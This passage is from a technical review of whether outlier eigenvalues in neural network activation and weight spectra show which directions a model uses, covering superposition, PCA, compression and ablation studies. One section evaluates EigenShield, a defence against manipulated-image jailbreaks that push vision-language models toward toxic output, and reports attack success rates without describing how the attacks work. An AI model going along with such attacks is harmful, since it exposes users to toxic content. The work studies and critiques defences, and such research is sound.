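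In a test on a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, the activation and gradient matrices for the attention heads' outputs resembled each other more than several baselines did. From the third layer on, the eigenvalues of the activation matrix were roughly proportional to those of the gradient matrix. In the second layer, they grew as the square of the gradient eigenvalues, and in the first layer as the cube. If the eigenvectors match, directions rank in the same order by variance and by squared sensitivity, but a thousandfold difference in variance in the first layer corresponds to only a tenfold difference in squared sensitivity.

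This is the best theoretical support for inferring a direction's importance from its variance, but the measurements differ from those in work on spectral outliers. Ziyin and colleagues rescaled every activation and gradient to length one, partly because rare extreme values might otherwise disturb the match. The largest outliers in raw activations often come from such values, so the result may not hold for them. The gradients also measure how sensitive the training loss is to a direction, so they don't identify which behaviour the direction affects.

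### Outliers without a useful signal

An outlier can appear with no training and no structure in the data. *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks* (Benigni and Péché, 2022) studies one layer with random weights and random inputs. In one example, each input coordinate is −1 or 1, the weights are Gaussian, the nonlinear function is (t² − 1)/√2, and there are ten samples per neuron. The paper's formula gives a largest eigenvalue of 2.2, well above the edge of the bulk at 1.73.

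This outlier comes from the average activations. Neurons with longer weight vectors have higher averages, and the matrix in the theorem is computed without subtracting the mean. Subtracting it would remove the outlier. If we swap the two distributions, so that the inputs are Gaussian and the weights are −1 or 1, the formula gives the same eigenvalue, but now the outlier arises because longer input vectors raise the activations of all the neurons together. This outlier survives mean subtraction and reflects only the length of the input vector, which may be unrelated to the task.

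Structure in the data can also pass through an untrained network. Wang and colleagues showed that random layers preserve strong input spikes, though each layer weakens them and may absorb them into the bulk. An outlier in a deep layer therefore doesn't prove that the network learned anything.

A linear readout may be unable to use the outliers even when they describe the data correctly. Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026) proved this for a version of the XOR problem in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*. Inputs come from four noisy clusters. The clusters centred at μ₁ and −μ₁ have the label 1, and those centred at μ₂ and −μ₂ have the label −1, where μ₁ and μ₂ are at right angles. The opposite clusters within each label cancel, so the average input for each label is zero.

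With random weights and a signal of fixed strength, the activations can have outliers that reflect μ₁ and μ₂, but all the outliers, including any created by the nonlinear function, are uncorrelated with the labels in the limit. In a simulation with 5,000 examples, the top two components separated the four clusters clearly, but no straight line separated the two labels. The theorem rules out only linear use of these outliers, because a later nonlinear layer could still compute the label by comparing the squared values along the two directions.

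Cranston and colleagues also identified changes that can produce an outlier correlated with the labels:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Number of examples | Weights | Can an outlier align with the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Proportional to d | Random | No |
| Grows as √n | Proportional to d | Random | Yes |
| Fixed | Proportional to d | Random plus one strong direction | Yes |
| Fixed | Proportional to d² | Random | Yes |

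The positive results also require a nonlinear function with nonzero average curvature, which rules out tanh. Where the signal grows or the weights have a strong direction, the largest outliers have no correlation with the labels, provided the function's average slope isn't zero. Their eigenvalues grow without limit as the network and dataset grow, while the label-aligned outlier stays at a fixed size. In these cases, the claim that larger outliers matter more is false for a linear readout of the label.

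### Superposition can hide every feature in the bulk

A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 independent features. Feature i has a value fᵢ and a random direction wᵢ, and the activation x is the sum of all the fᵢwᵢ. If every feature has the same variance s², the activation covariance is

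C = s² Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ

This covariance has the same form as the sample covariance of 10,000 noise vectors in 1,000 dimensions, with features taking the place of samples. Its eigenvalues therefore follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution for γ = 0.1 and lie between 0.47 and 1.73 times their mean, which is 10s². This spread is a property of the true covariance, so collecting more text does not shrink it. No eigenvalue separates from the rest, even though all the variance comes from features.

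A later layer could still use every feature. Suppose each feature equals 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 otherwise, so about ten are active at once. The dot product wᵢ·x then equals fᵢ plus interference from the other features, and this interference has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A neuron that responds only when the dot product exceeds 0.5 would detect feature i with few errors.

The spectrum does not identify these directions. The variance along wᵢ is about 1.1 times the mean eigenvalue, because the other 9,999 features together contribute ten times as much variance there as feature i does. The squared cosine between a principal component and a feature direction averages less than 0.002. Ablating one component would slightly disturb all 10,000 features without removing any.

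The conclusion drawn from this spectrum depends on how the researcher chooses the edge. Fitting a Marchenko-Pastur curve with an adjustable γ would give a nearly perfect match, which would suggest that the layer contains only noise. But with a million independent samples and σ² set to the mean eigenvalue, the edge would be 1.06 times the mean, and about 400 of the 1,000 components would count as outliers. Those 400 differ from the rest only because the random feature directions happen to be slightly more crowded around them.

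One feature can stand out if it varies much more than the others. The theory of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi implies that its variance must be more than about 4.2 times theirs, even with unlimited data:

| Variance relative to the other features | Top eigenvalue, relative to the mean of the bulk | Squared cosine with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 (the edge) | 0 |
| 7 | 1.87 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 3.05 | 0.97 |

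A feature's variance depends on how often it is active and how large its values are. A feature that equals 1 on half of all tokens has about 250 times the variance of one that equals 1 on a thousandth of them. The rare feature could still determine the output every time it appears.

Principal component analysis could not list all these features in any case, because it returns at most 1,000 directions. Shi and colleagues note that finding more requires a larger dictionary of candidate directions, but that enlarging the dictionary is not enough to identify which candidates are the model's features.

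### Real features are correlated

The features in this construction are independent, which is unrealistic. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a block of text. Words such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together. The autoencoder can place their directions close together, so that each word helps reconstruct the other, instead of spreading them out to avoid interference.

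Weight decay and tight compression encourage a network to project features onto their top principal components, because this requires smaller weights. Keeping 10,000 features apart takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, whereas projecting them onto 1,000 principal components takes only 1,000. The projection loses little if the data vary mostly within those components. In a network that does this, high-variance components reflect real structure that the decoder uses.

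*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found a similar trade-off with six features arranged in three correlated pairs. When features were active at most about 5% of the time, the network stored all six separately, in superposition. When they were active about 25% to 50% of the time, each pair collapsed into its principal component. Principal components therefore describe what a network stores better when its features are correlated and often active.

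Even then, a component need not correspond to one feature. Prieto and colleagues found that the learned directions for the twelve months form a circle in their top two components, matching the circle in the text statistics. The two components capture this circle together, but neither represents a particular month.

### When components mix features

Principal components can fail to recover features even when there are only two. Suppose an activation is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂, where the features f₁ and f₂ are independent with variance 1, and w₁ and w₂ are unit vectors whose cosine is 0.5. The top eigenvector of the covariance, PC1, points along w₁ + w₂ and has variance 1.5. The second, PC2, points along w₁ − w₂ and has variance 0.5. PC1 lies 30 degrees from each feature's direction. The value along PC1 is proportional to f₁ + f₂ and the value along PC2 is proportional to f₁ − f₂, so both components mix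 the two features.

Suppose the network's output is f₁, produced by a linear readout that ignores f₂. This readout has a squared gain of 1/3 along PC1 and 1 along PC2. Removing either component therefore changes the output by a mean square of 0.5, even though PC1 has three times the variance of PC2. If the output is f₁ − f₂ instead, removing PC1 has no effect.

Noise can hide one of the two components. Suppose the activations also contain noise with variance 2.5 in every direction, and the researcher has ten samples per dimension. The spike strengths are then 0.6 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.32. PC1 therefore appears as an outlier, but PC2, which is needed to tell the features apart, stays in the bulk.

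Unequal variances reduce the mixing, but only for the stronger feature. If f₁ has ten times the variance of f₂, PC1 lies within 3 degrees of w₁. PC2 is still about 33 degrees from w₂, because the components must be at right angles.

Principal component analysis can't identify the directions of two perpendicular features if their variances are equal. The variance is then the same in every direction within their plane, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid eigenvectors, and chance determines which ones a finite sample gives. Nearly equal variances have a similar effect. If the variances are 10 and 9.9, sampling error in 10,000 independent samples typically rotates the components away from the features by tens of degrees. A million samples would reduce the rotation to a few degrees.

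Ziyin and colleagues proved that if activations, gradients and weights all align fully on both sides of a layer, so that variance and sensitivity are perfectly paired, all nonzero eigenvalues of the activation matrix are equal. The spectrum then identifies the subspace that the network uses, but not which directions within it are separate variables.

### When the inference from outlier to use is sound

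The conditions depend on what one wants to conclude:

- **The output depends on the outlier.** For a linear readout, it is enough that the squared gain along the outlier is at least as large as the average in the bulk, since the outlier has more variance. Small initial weights, weight decay and training close to convergence make adequate gain more likely, but gradients can measure it directly. In a nonlinear network, an ablation has to confirm the result.
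- **Larger outliers matter more.** As variance rises, squared sensitivity must not fall faster than variance grows. The relationship that Ziyin and colleagues found satisfies this easily, but the XOR results violate it for the label.
- **Training produced the outlier.** It must be much weaker or absent in an untrained copy of the network given the same inputs. Otherwise it may come from the inputs or from the nonlinear function.
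- **The outlier is a single variable.** The strong features must be few, uncorrelated and nearly orthogonal, and their variances must differ by much more than the sampling error. If they don't, the safest claim is about the subspace that several outliers span.
- **The outlier serves a particular task.** The covariance and the sensitivity must come from inputs for that task, and the sensitivity must refer to the task's output. Components computed from general text combine the variation of many tasks.
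- **Nothing in the bulk is used.** Every used direction must have enough variance to pass the detection threshold. A network that relies on many features in superposition cannot meet this condition unless each of them varies far more than the background formed by the others, which is impossible when they all have similar variance.

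## What happens when a model keeps only its high-variance activation directions?

If a network used only its outlier directions, projecting its activations onto them and discarding everything else would change the output little. Researchers have run versions of this test on language models and on a small network for nuclear physics, and some compression and security methods depend on the same kind of projection. The test can show whether the kept directions are sufficient, but not whether they are necessary.

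### GPT-2 with 8, 64 or 256 components

Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream onto its top principal components at blocks 3 to 8 of 12. After block 3, two of the 768 components accounted for 90% of the variance. Massive activations probably cause this, since *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a massive activation at the first token makes one direction dominate.

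Salfati measured the damage using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 47 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 | 0 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |

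Assigning equal probability to all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens would increase the loss by 7.0, and keeping only eight components increased it by more than half that amount.

The top two components inflate the percentages of variance kept. If they hold 90% of the variance at every projected block, 8 components keep only about half of the variance outside the top two, 64 keep 90% and 256 keep 99%. That makes the collapse with 8 components less surprising, but perplexity still tripled when the model lost about 1% of the variance outside the top two.

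The experiment shows that the top components are not sufficient for GPT-2's predictions. They may still be necessary, but Salfati didn't test this by removing them and keeping the rest. Salfati also didn't try keeping 256 random directions. If that had produced a perplexity in the tens of thousands, the top components would be far more useful than most directions, though still not sufficient.

Projecting at six blocks also compounds the damage. The next projection removes anything a block writes outside the kept subspace, and each block receives activations unlike those it was trained on. In another of Salfati's experiments, replacing the last block of Mistral 7B, a larger language model, with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, but replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151.

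Salfati kept round numbers of components and did not compute a Marchenko-Pastur edge. The fitting data contained 8,192 tokens, so γ is about 0.094 and the edge is 1.71σ². If σ² is the median eigenvalue, fewer than 384 components can be outliers. The top 256 might include all the outliers or miss many, and the smaller sets probably left some out. We therefore can't tell from the table how GPT-2 would perform if it kept exactly the outlier components.

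### Removing only the lowest-variance components

Research on compression provides a more direct test of the bulk. *SliceGPT* (2024) presents a method that rotates a model's activations into their principal components, then deletes the components with the lowest variance by cutting the matching rows and columns out of the weights. Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *IrekoGPT*, applied it to four newer models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

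| Model | All components | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.93 | 6.82 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 11.29 | 19.41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.75 | 12.69 | 16.36 | 23.31 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.71 | 18.51 | 20.42 | 23.39 |

Rotating the activations without deleting anything changed perplexity by at most 0.03, so the deletions caused nearly all of the damage.

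If we set σ² to the median eigenvalue, as Ettori and colleagues do at the start of their fitting procedure for RMT-KD, the edge lies above the median. At least half of the components are then in the bulk, and the lowest 10% are well inside it. Removing that 10% raised perplexity by 8% to 30%. With this choice of σ², some causal directions in these four models are therefore not outliers, at least when the behavior is predicting ordinary text.

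The damage depends on how the components are computed as well as how many are removed. SliceGPT cuts the model from the first layer to the last, computing each layer's components from activations that the earlier cuts have already changed. Moriello and colleagues also tested a version that computes all the components from the intact model. With 35% of the components removed from Llama 3.1 8B, that version had a perplexity of 57.19, compared with 27.02 for SliceGPT. About a third of that version's increase in loss therefore came from using components that no longer suited the altered activations.

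Variance is still a better guide to what to delete than some alternatives. *SliceGPT* reports that deleting only a few of the weight rows or columns with the smallest norms raised perplexity into the thousands.

Accuracy on particular tasks can also drop sharply when perplexity on general text rises only modestly. In *Beyond Variance*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) projected the inputs of Mistral 7B's linear layers onto the top half of their principal components. Perplexity rose only from 5.24 to 6.12, but accuracy fell from 62.3% to 51.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and from 54.1% to 42.8% on LAMA, a fill-in-the-blank test of factual knowledge.

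A subspace with the same number of dimensions, chosen with the help of the loss gradients, scored 57.8% on MMLU and 50.4% on LAMA. The gap between the two subspaces shows that the highest-variance directions were not the most useful ones to keep.

Shihab and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge often lies in low-variance directions to which the loss is highly sensitive. But accuracy also fell on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from 49.8% to 41.2%. This relative loss of 17% is the same as on MMLU and slightly less than the 21% on LAMA. The discarded half therefore mattered, but these scores give little reason to think it mattered for facts in particular.

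### Do the top components line up with predictive directions?

Salfati also compared principal components with the directions that best predict a later layer. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each of two sets of activations, whose values correlate most strongly. Salfati applied it to the 4,096-dimensional outputs of block 15 and the final block of Mistral 7B. The top 128 CCA directions had "only 4% overlap" with the top 128 principal components, which the paper's abstract describes as "96% uncorrelated".

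The paper doesn't define overlap, and how to interpret the 4% figure depends on the definition. One common measure is the mean squared cosine, the average share of a unit vector's squared length that remains when we project it from one subspace onto the other. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces would score 128/4,096, or 3.1%, so 4% would be close to chance. Another measure pairs up directions in the two subspaces as closely as possible and averages their cosines. Random subspaces would score about 15% on this measure, so 4% would be well below chance.

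Even an overlap at chance level would be weak evidence about causal use, because CCA ignores how much a direction varies. A direction with tiny variance can rank first if its values correlate strongly with the final block, even if removing it would hardly change the output. CCA also measures correlation rather than the effect of an intervention.

Some of the 128 "predictive" directions may also reflect chance patterns in the calibration text, because Salfati fitted CCA on only 8,192 tokens, with 4,096 dimensions on each side. With that little data, CCA without a penalty would find a perfect correlation even between two sets of unrelated noise. Salfati used a penalty that reduces this overfitting but doesn't report how much remained.

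*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) similarly reports a prediction direction 83.8 degrees from the principal variance axes on one set of prompts and 85.8 degrees on a more diverse set. These angles are weak evidence that variance and prediction are separate, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are typically within about two degrees of a right angle, so we would expect unrelated directions to be nearly orthogonal. A direction can also be almost at right angles to PC1 and still have a large variance of its own.

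### A network for which a few components are enough

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) studied a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Its inputs are the numbers of protons and neutrons and the property to predict. At various layers, they kept the first k principal components of the activations, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network. Relatively few components recovered most of the performance.

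They also intervened within the top components. The vectors representing different proton and neutron numbers form a helix in the first three components. Lengthening a helix fitted to these vectors shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. These changes resemble adjustments to two terms of a standard physics formula for binding energy. The projection shows that a few components are nearly sufficient, and the helix interventions show that moving along those components changes the network's predictions in an interpretable way.

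The most plausible reason for the contrast with GPT-2 is that the nuclear task is much narrower. The dataset contains 3,363 nuclei, each identified by two whole numbers, and the network predicts at most ten properties. Most of these properties depend on the same few quantities, such as the total number of protons and neutrons. A few directions can hold most of the information the task requires, and training is unlikely to create large variation along any others. GPT-2 scores 50,257 possible next tokens in text on any subject, so its output can depend on thousands of properties that each matter only occasionally and therefore add little variance.

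Other evidence fits this explanation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines small transformers trained on artificial data generated by a few hidden factors. Information about the factors appeared only in the top 12 singular vectors. In Liu and Chen's patching experiments on Pythia, a general language model, most of the usable signal for a narrow task still lay within the top 32 components computed from that task's prompts. This suggests that the breadth of the inputs used to compute the components matters as well as the breadth of the training.

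The two projection experiments also differ in other ways. Massive activations probably inflate GPT-2's variance percentages, and small errors may affect perplexity differently than they affect the squared error of a smooth prediction. Training the same architecture on tasks of increasing breadth and repeating the projection would distinguish between these explanations.

Kitouni and colleagues call the pattern "fairly universal" and cite SliceGPT as an example from language models. But the cuts in the table above leave at least 70% of the components, or thousands of directions in the larger Llama models. These results are compatible with some redundancy in language models, but they don't show that a few components are enough.

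### Projection followed by retraining

Ettori and colleagues describe the directions kept by their compression method, RMT-KD, as causal, which is a stronger claim than SliceGPT makes. RMT-KD trains a network until its accuracy passes a threshold, projects a layer onto the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie above the Marchenko-Pastur edge, and narrows the later layers to match. It then retrains the smaller network to match both the correct labels and the outputs of the network before the cut. It repeats this cycle layer by layer.

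The method removed an average of 80.9% of BERT-base's parameters across three language tasks. The paper's results table lists a 1.8% gain in accuracy, while its abstract gives a 2% loss. Either way, the compressed network performed about as well as the original.

The retraining makes this result hard to interpret, because if the projection removed something the network needed, the remaining weights could relearn it from the labels and the earlier network's outputs. The result shows that a much smaller network can learn these tasks when it starts from the outlier subspace. To show that choosing the outlier directions mattered, one would have to project other copies of the network onto random subspaces of the same size, retrain them in the same way and find that they did worse. The paper instead compares RMT-KD with other compression methods, such as DistilBERT, which differ from it in many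 respects. Measuring accuracy after each projection but before retraining would also show how much the original network relied on the discarded directions.

All three tasks are also narrow, requiring only a choice between two labels: whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a passage answers a question. The final linear readout for such a choice needs only one direction. Ettori and colleagues removed 47.7% of the parameters from ResNet-50, an image classifier they tested on ten categories. These cases are closer to the nuclear network than to a general language model, so they give little reason to expect that a model like GPT-2 would still perform well after the same treatment.

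### EigenShield's "causal" subspace

EigenShield, the defense from Darabi and colleagues, projects image embeddings onto a supposedly causal subspace before a vision-language model processes them. This is meant to remove the subtle changes attackers make to images to provoke harmful responses.

The method starts with the eigenvectors above the Marchenko-Pastur edge and gives each one a score. For each outlier direction, Darabi and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to reconstruct images from information about how they align with that direction. They do this ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the validation images each time, and measure how far the distribution of reconstructed features is from the real one. The score is

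α = e^ρ, where ρ = median error − 10th percentile of the errors

A low score counts as evidence that the direction is causal, but the score measures only how consistent the errors are, regardless of their size. A direction with an error of 100 in all ten runs would get α = 1, the best possible score. A direction with a median error of 1 and a 10th percentile of 0.2 would get a worse score of 2.2, even though its reconstructions are far more accurate. The calculation also doesn't use the vision-language model's output.

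The method then labels the best-scoring 75% of outliers causal, however good or bad their scores are. The smallest eigenvalue in this group becomes the cutoff for new images, and the method keeps every direction with an eigenvalue at least that large. Suppose 15 of 20 outliers are labeled causal. If the outlier with the smallest eigenvalue is among those 15, the method keeps all 20, including the five that were not labeled causal. If the scores were unrelated to the eigenvalues, this would happen three times out of four.

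Darabi and colleagues also offer a mathematical justification. They assume that knowing an image's value along a causal direction reduces uncertainty about the image, and conclude that the direction carries information about the image. This is circular, because information here is defined as the reduction in uncertainty. Almost any direction along which images vary would satisfy the assumption, and the argument doesn't involve the model's output.

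In tests, attacks that combined manipulated images with prompts designed to elicit toxic text succeeded against the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B in 81.61% of cases without a defense, 24.73% with the best competing defense, and 19.20% with EigenShield. For MiniGPT-4, EigenShield reduced the success rate from 37.20% to 20.37%.

These results support the claim that the projection disrupts the attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that the kept directions are causal, because many changes to an image can disrupt a carefully optimized attack. Blurring the images, for example, reduced the success rate on LLaVA to 39.03%. With clean images and the same kind of prompts, the rate was only 1.1%, so a filter that erased the image might do better than EigenShield. The main results measure how harmful the responses are, but not whether the models can still describe ordinary images correctly. The paper also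 reports no comparison with a random subspace of the same size or with one taken from the bulk.

One result conflicts with the explanation that excluding outliers filters out the attack. Darabi and colleagues varied the share of outliers labelled causal from 50% to 90%, and attack success generally fell as the share rose. If the excluded outliers contained the attack, keeping more of them should have made the attacks more successful. The researchers attribute the improvement to greater model capacity, which is a different explanation.

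### Predicting errors from a spectrum

*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) uses one framework for both compression and the detection of false answers. The thesis describes outlier eigenvalues as "carriers of causal information" and proposes that spectral statistics can distinguish causal representations from noise-like variation. The compression method, RMT-KD, is at least an intervention because it changes the network's activations, but the detector, EigenTrack, only observes them, so its accuracy shows a correlation between the spectrum and the label.

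EigenTrack computes 22 statistics from a sliding window of activations, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law. A small recurrent network processes these statistics in sequence and learns from labelled examples to separate true answers from false ones. Ettori and colleagues report AUROC values from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

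The labeling method makes these values hard to interpret. For each passage, the model answered either the question that belongs to it or an unrelated one written by another language model. Answers to the matching question were labeled true and answers to the unrelated one false, with a language model checking consistency. The detector could therefore succeed by detecting that the question does not fit the passage, even if the spectrum contains no information about truth. Comparing true and false answers to the same questions would avoid this problem.

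The measured spectra also fit the proposed explanation only partly. If false answers came from a loss of structure, their largest eigenvalues should be smaller. Ettori and colleagues found that false answers had flatter spectra that were closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law, but the sums of their leading eigenvalues were larger. Larger activations overall could raise the leading eigenvalues without making the spectrum more structured.

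To find out which statistics mattered, they trained detectors on every combination of three of the 22 statistics. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the best combination had an AUROC of 0.79 and the worst 0.70, while using all 22 gave 0.89. The best combinations typically included the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law, leading eigenvalues or spectral gaps. This shows which statistics help the detector, but the language model might not use the corresponding directions.

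A detector based on a different part of random matrix theory associates resemblance to a random matrix with correct answers instead. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) analyzes the spectra of attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different tokens. One of its statistics is the ratio of the smaller to the larger of two neighbouring gaps between eigenvalues, averaged over all such pairs. This average is about 0.536 for a large random symmetric matrix and about 0.386 for eigenvalues placed independently at random. The paper reports that attention spectra resemble those of a random matrix when the model reasons correctly and independently placed eigenvalues when it hallucinates. Its full detector had an AUROC of 0.750 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 0.643 for the best method based on the model's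 output probabilities.

The two detectors measure different properties of the spectra of different matrices, so both patterns could be real. But resemblance to a random matrix can't be a general sign that a network has stopped computing anything useful, because here it accompanies correct answers.

To test whether activation outliers help a model answer correctly, one could remove them while the model answers a fixed set of questions, then repeat the questions with an equal amount of variance removed from other directions instead, and compare how often the answers become false. If removing the outliers caused more false answers but had little effect on general fluency, that would be evidence, unlike a high AUROC, that the model uses them for accuracy.

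## What do outliers in weight matrices add to the case?

An outlier in a weight matrix is a singular value larger than would be expected from a random matrix of the same shape. It is evidence of how strongly the matrix amplifies a particular input direction, which the activation covariance does not measure.

Any weight matrix W is a sum of terms νuvᵀ, one for each singular value ν. For each term, the layer measures its input x along the right singular vector v, multiplies the result by ν and writes it along the left singular vector u. Setting ν to zero changes the layer's output by −ν(v·x)u, which has a mean square of

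ν²(vᵀCv + (v·μ)²)

where C is the covariance of the layer's inputs and μ is their average. Zero-ablating v in the input to this one matrix would have exactly the same effect. Deleting singular values is therefore a causal test of directions in activation space, although it leaves every other matrix free to read from v.

The formula also shows that a small singular value can contribute more than a larger one. If the averages are zero, a singular value of 0.5 on a direction with variance 100 contributes 25 to the mean square, while a singular value of 1.5 on a direction with variance 1 contributes 2.25.

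### Weights start out random

Weights have a much clearer noise baseline than activations, because developers normally fill each matrix with independent random numbers of a chosen variance before training. The layer's shape fixes the aspect ratio, so a researcher can't turn bulk values into outliers by collecting more text. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) found that the spectra of untrained weights follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, so a later departure means training changed the matrix.

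In their trained networks, much of the spectrum still looked random, as did most singular vectors except those with the largest singular values. They concluded that most of a weight matrix contains no relevant information. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) goes further, describing a few outliers as holding nearly all of a network's information and citing evidence that zeroing the bulk doesn't reduce accuracy.

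But a spectrum that looks random doesn't prove that training left the matrix unchanged, because singular values don't show which way the singular vectors point. A layer could store thousands of unrelated associations along random-looking directions and still have a spectrum close to the Marchenko-Pastur law, just as features in superposition can form a bulk.

Training can also produce a spectrum with no clear bulk. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, by Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, cites Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's finding that well-trained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra. In a heavy-tailed spectrum, the number of large eigenvalues falls off gradually, often as a power of their size. If the number above a cutoff falls as one over the cutoff squared, for example, raising the cutoff by 10% removes about 17% of the outliers wherever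 the cutoff starts, so there is no natural place to put it.

The distribution of individual weights can be heavy-tailed too. In the query matrices of Llama 3 8B, Dewage and colleagues removed 883,337 weights whose magnitude exceeded four standard deviations. If the weights were Gaussian, about 34,000 would be that large.

Trained weights can be heavy-tailed or have unequal variances, so the Marchenko-Pastur edge needs checking against a null model built from the weights themselves. *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (2026), which tests the singular values of small matrices added during fine-tuning, calls for such empirical nulls for this reason. One option is to shuffle a matrix's entries many times and compare its singular values with those of the shuffled copies. Shuffling keeps every extreme weight but destroys the arrangement, so a singular value larger than those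 of the shuffled copies reflects how training arranged the weights.

### Small singular values that matter

Staats and colleagues found that the weight matrices of three transformers, BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B, depart from the random baseline at both ends of the spectrum. Large outliers were most prominent in the query matrices, which help each attention head choose the tokens it copies from. The attention-output matrices, which write the copied information back to the residual stream, were closest to the random baseline.

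Whether a weight matrix can have outliers at the low end depends on its shape. The singular values of a random square matrix extend almost to zero, which leaves no room for outliers below the noise band. BERT's up-projection matrices, which expand a 768-dimensional vector to 3,072 hidden units, start with singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 in suitable units, so they initially respond to every input direction. A singular value of 0.2 after training would be an outlier, because training must have reduced the matrix's response to the corresponding input direction.

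BERT's weight outliers overlap with the eigenvectors of the activation covariance at both ends of the spectrum, and Pythia's up- and down-projection matrices have the same pattern. After only 1,000 training steps, Pythia's largest singular vectors had begun to align with the activations in every type of matrix, but the smallest ones aligned much later.

We would expect gradient descent to produce the early alignment. Each training step changes W by a multiple of δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output. The right singular vector of this change points along x. Over many steps, the weights accumulate the input directions that vary together with the error. This pushes weight outliers towards high-variance activation directions, but only if those directions help reduce the error.

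Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into tenths by size. To test whether the values matter, they zeroed one tenth at a time in every matrix of one type and measured perplexity on text from books. Removing the largest tenth always did substantial damage. For query, key and value matrices, removing smaller values did less damage. For the up- and down-projections, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a middle tenth.

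Magnitude can't explain that result, since the middle singular values are larger. Either the inputs vary more or have a larger average along the smallest singular vectors, or later layers are more sensitive to the outputs along those vectors. A compression method that keeps only singular values above the noise band would delete the smallest ones. The result fits better with a rule that treats values on either side of the band as a sign of use. In the latest version of their paper, Staats and colleagues report that zeroing the values outside the band raises perplexity far more than removing values inside it.

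### Does fine-tuning use the small singular values?

Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values and then fine-tuned, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs, but when they removed the smallest tenth after fine-tuning, it fell sharply. They conclude that these values become important only through fine-tuning.

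The experiment could give the same result even if the small singular values were equally important before and after fine-tuning, because only a model that loses them before fine-tuning can then learn to do without them. This explanation is supported by the Pythia results, where the smallest values of the up- and down-projections mattered in a model that had not been fine-tuned. Measuring how well BERT fills in missing words after the removal but before fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations.

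The sharp drop does show that the fine-tuned BERT depends on singular values that an upper cutoff would discard. According to the latest version of the paper, the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning, although a ranking by size would put it last.

Fine-tuning can also change a layer without producing any new outlier. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) studies LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a matrix of low rank. Instead of assuming the Marchenko-Pastur law, it uses the layer's actual singular values σᵢ. For a square matrix, adding a single term of strength θ along random directions creates a new singular value at a point z above the existing ones, where

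average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) = 1/θ

If the original matrix is random, an update of strength θ produces an outlier only if θ is more than half the largest existing singular value. A weaker update doesn't stand out from the bulk of singular values, but it still changes the layer's output by θ times the input's component along the new direction.

### A network that depends on random weights

A weight matrix can be useful even if it is never trained. Staats and colleagues trained two small networks to sort images into ten categories, but froze the first two layers of one network at their random starting values. That network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the fully trained network and 10% for guessing.

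They then zeroed singular values in the first two layers until they had removed 80% of their sum. The fully trained network kept 50% accuracy, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use whatever the random layers output, including details carried by directions that don't stand out in the weight spectrum.

A related experiment used lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. The lazy network reached 44% accuracy, and removing the smallest 20% of its singular values significantly reduced its accuracy. The same removal had a negligible effect on a normally trained network with 53% accuracy. The clear baseline for weights is therefore a baseline for detecting what training changed. A bulk singular value may be unchanged by training, but later layers may still depend on it.

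### Removing a third of the singular values from Mistral 7B

Dewage and colleagues tested outliers in the attention layers of larger language models. In each attention head, the query and key matrices determine which tokens to copy from, the value matrix determines what to copy, and the output matrix writes the result. The researchers zeroed either every singular value above their threshold or a random selection of those below it, then measured accuracy on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), MMLU (exam questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

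| Model | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
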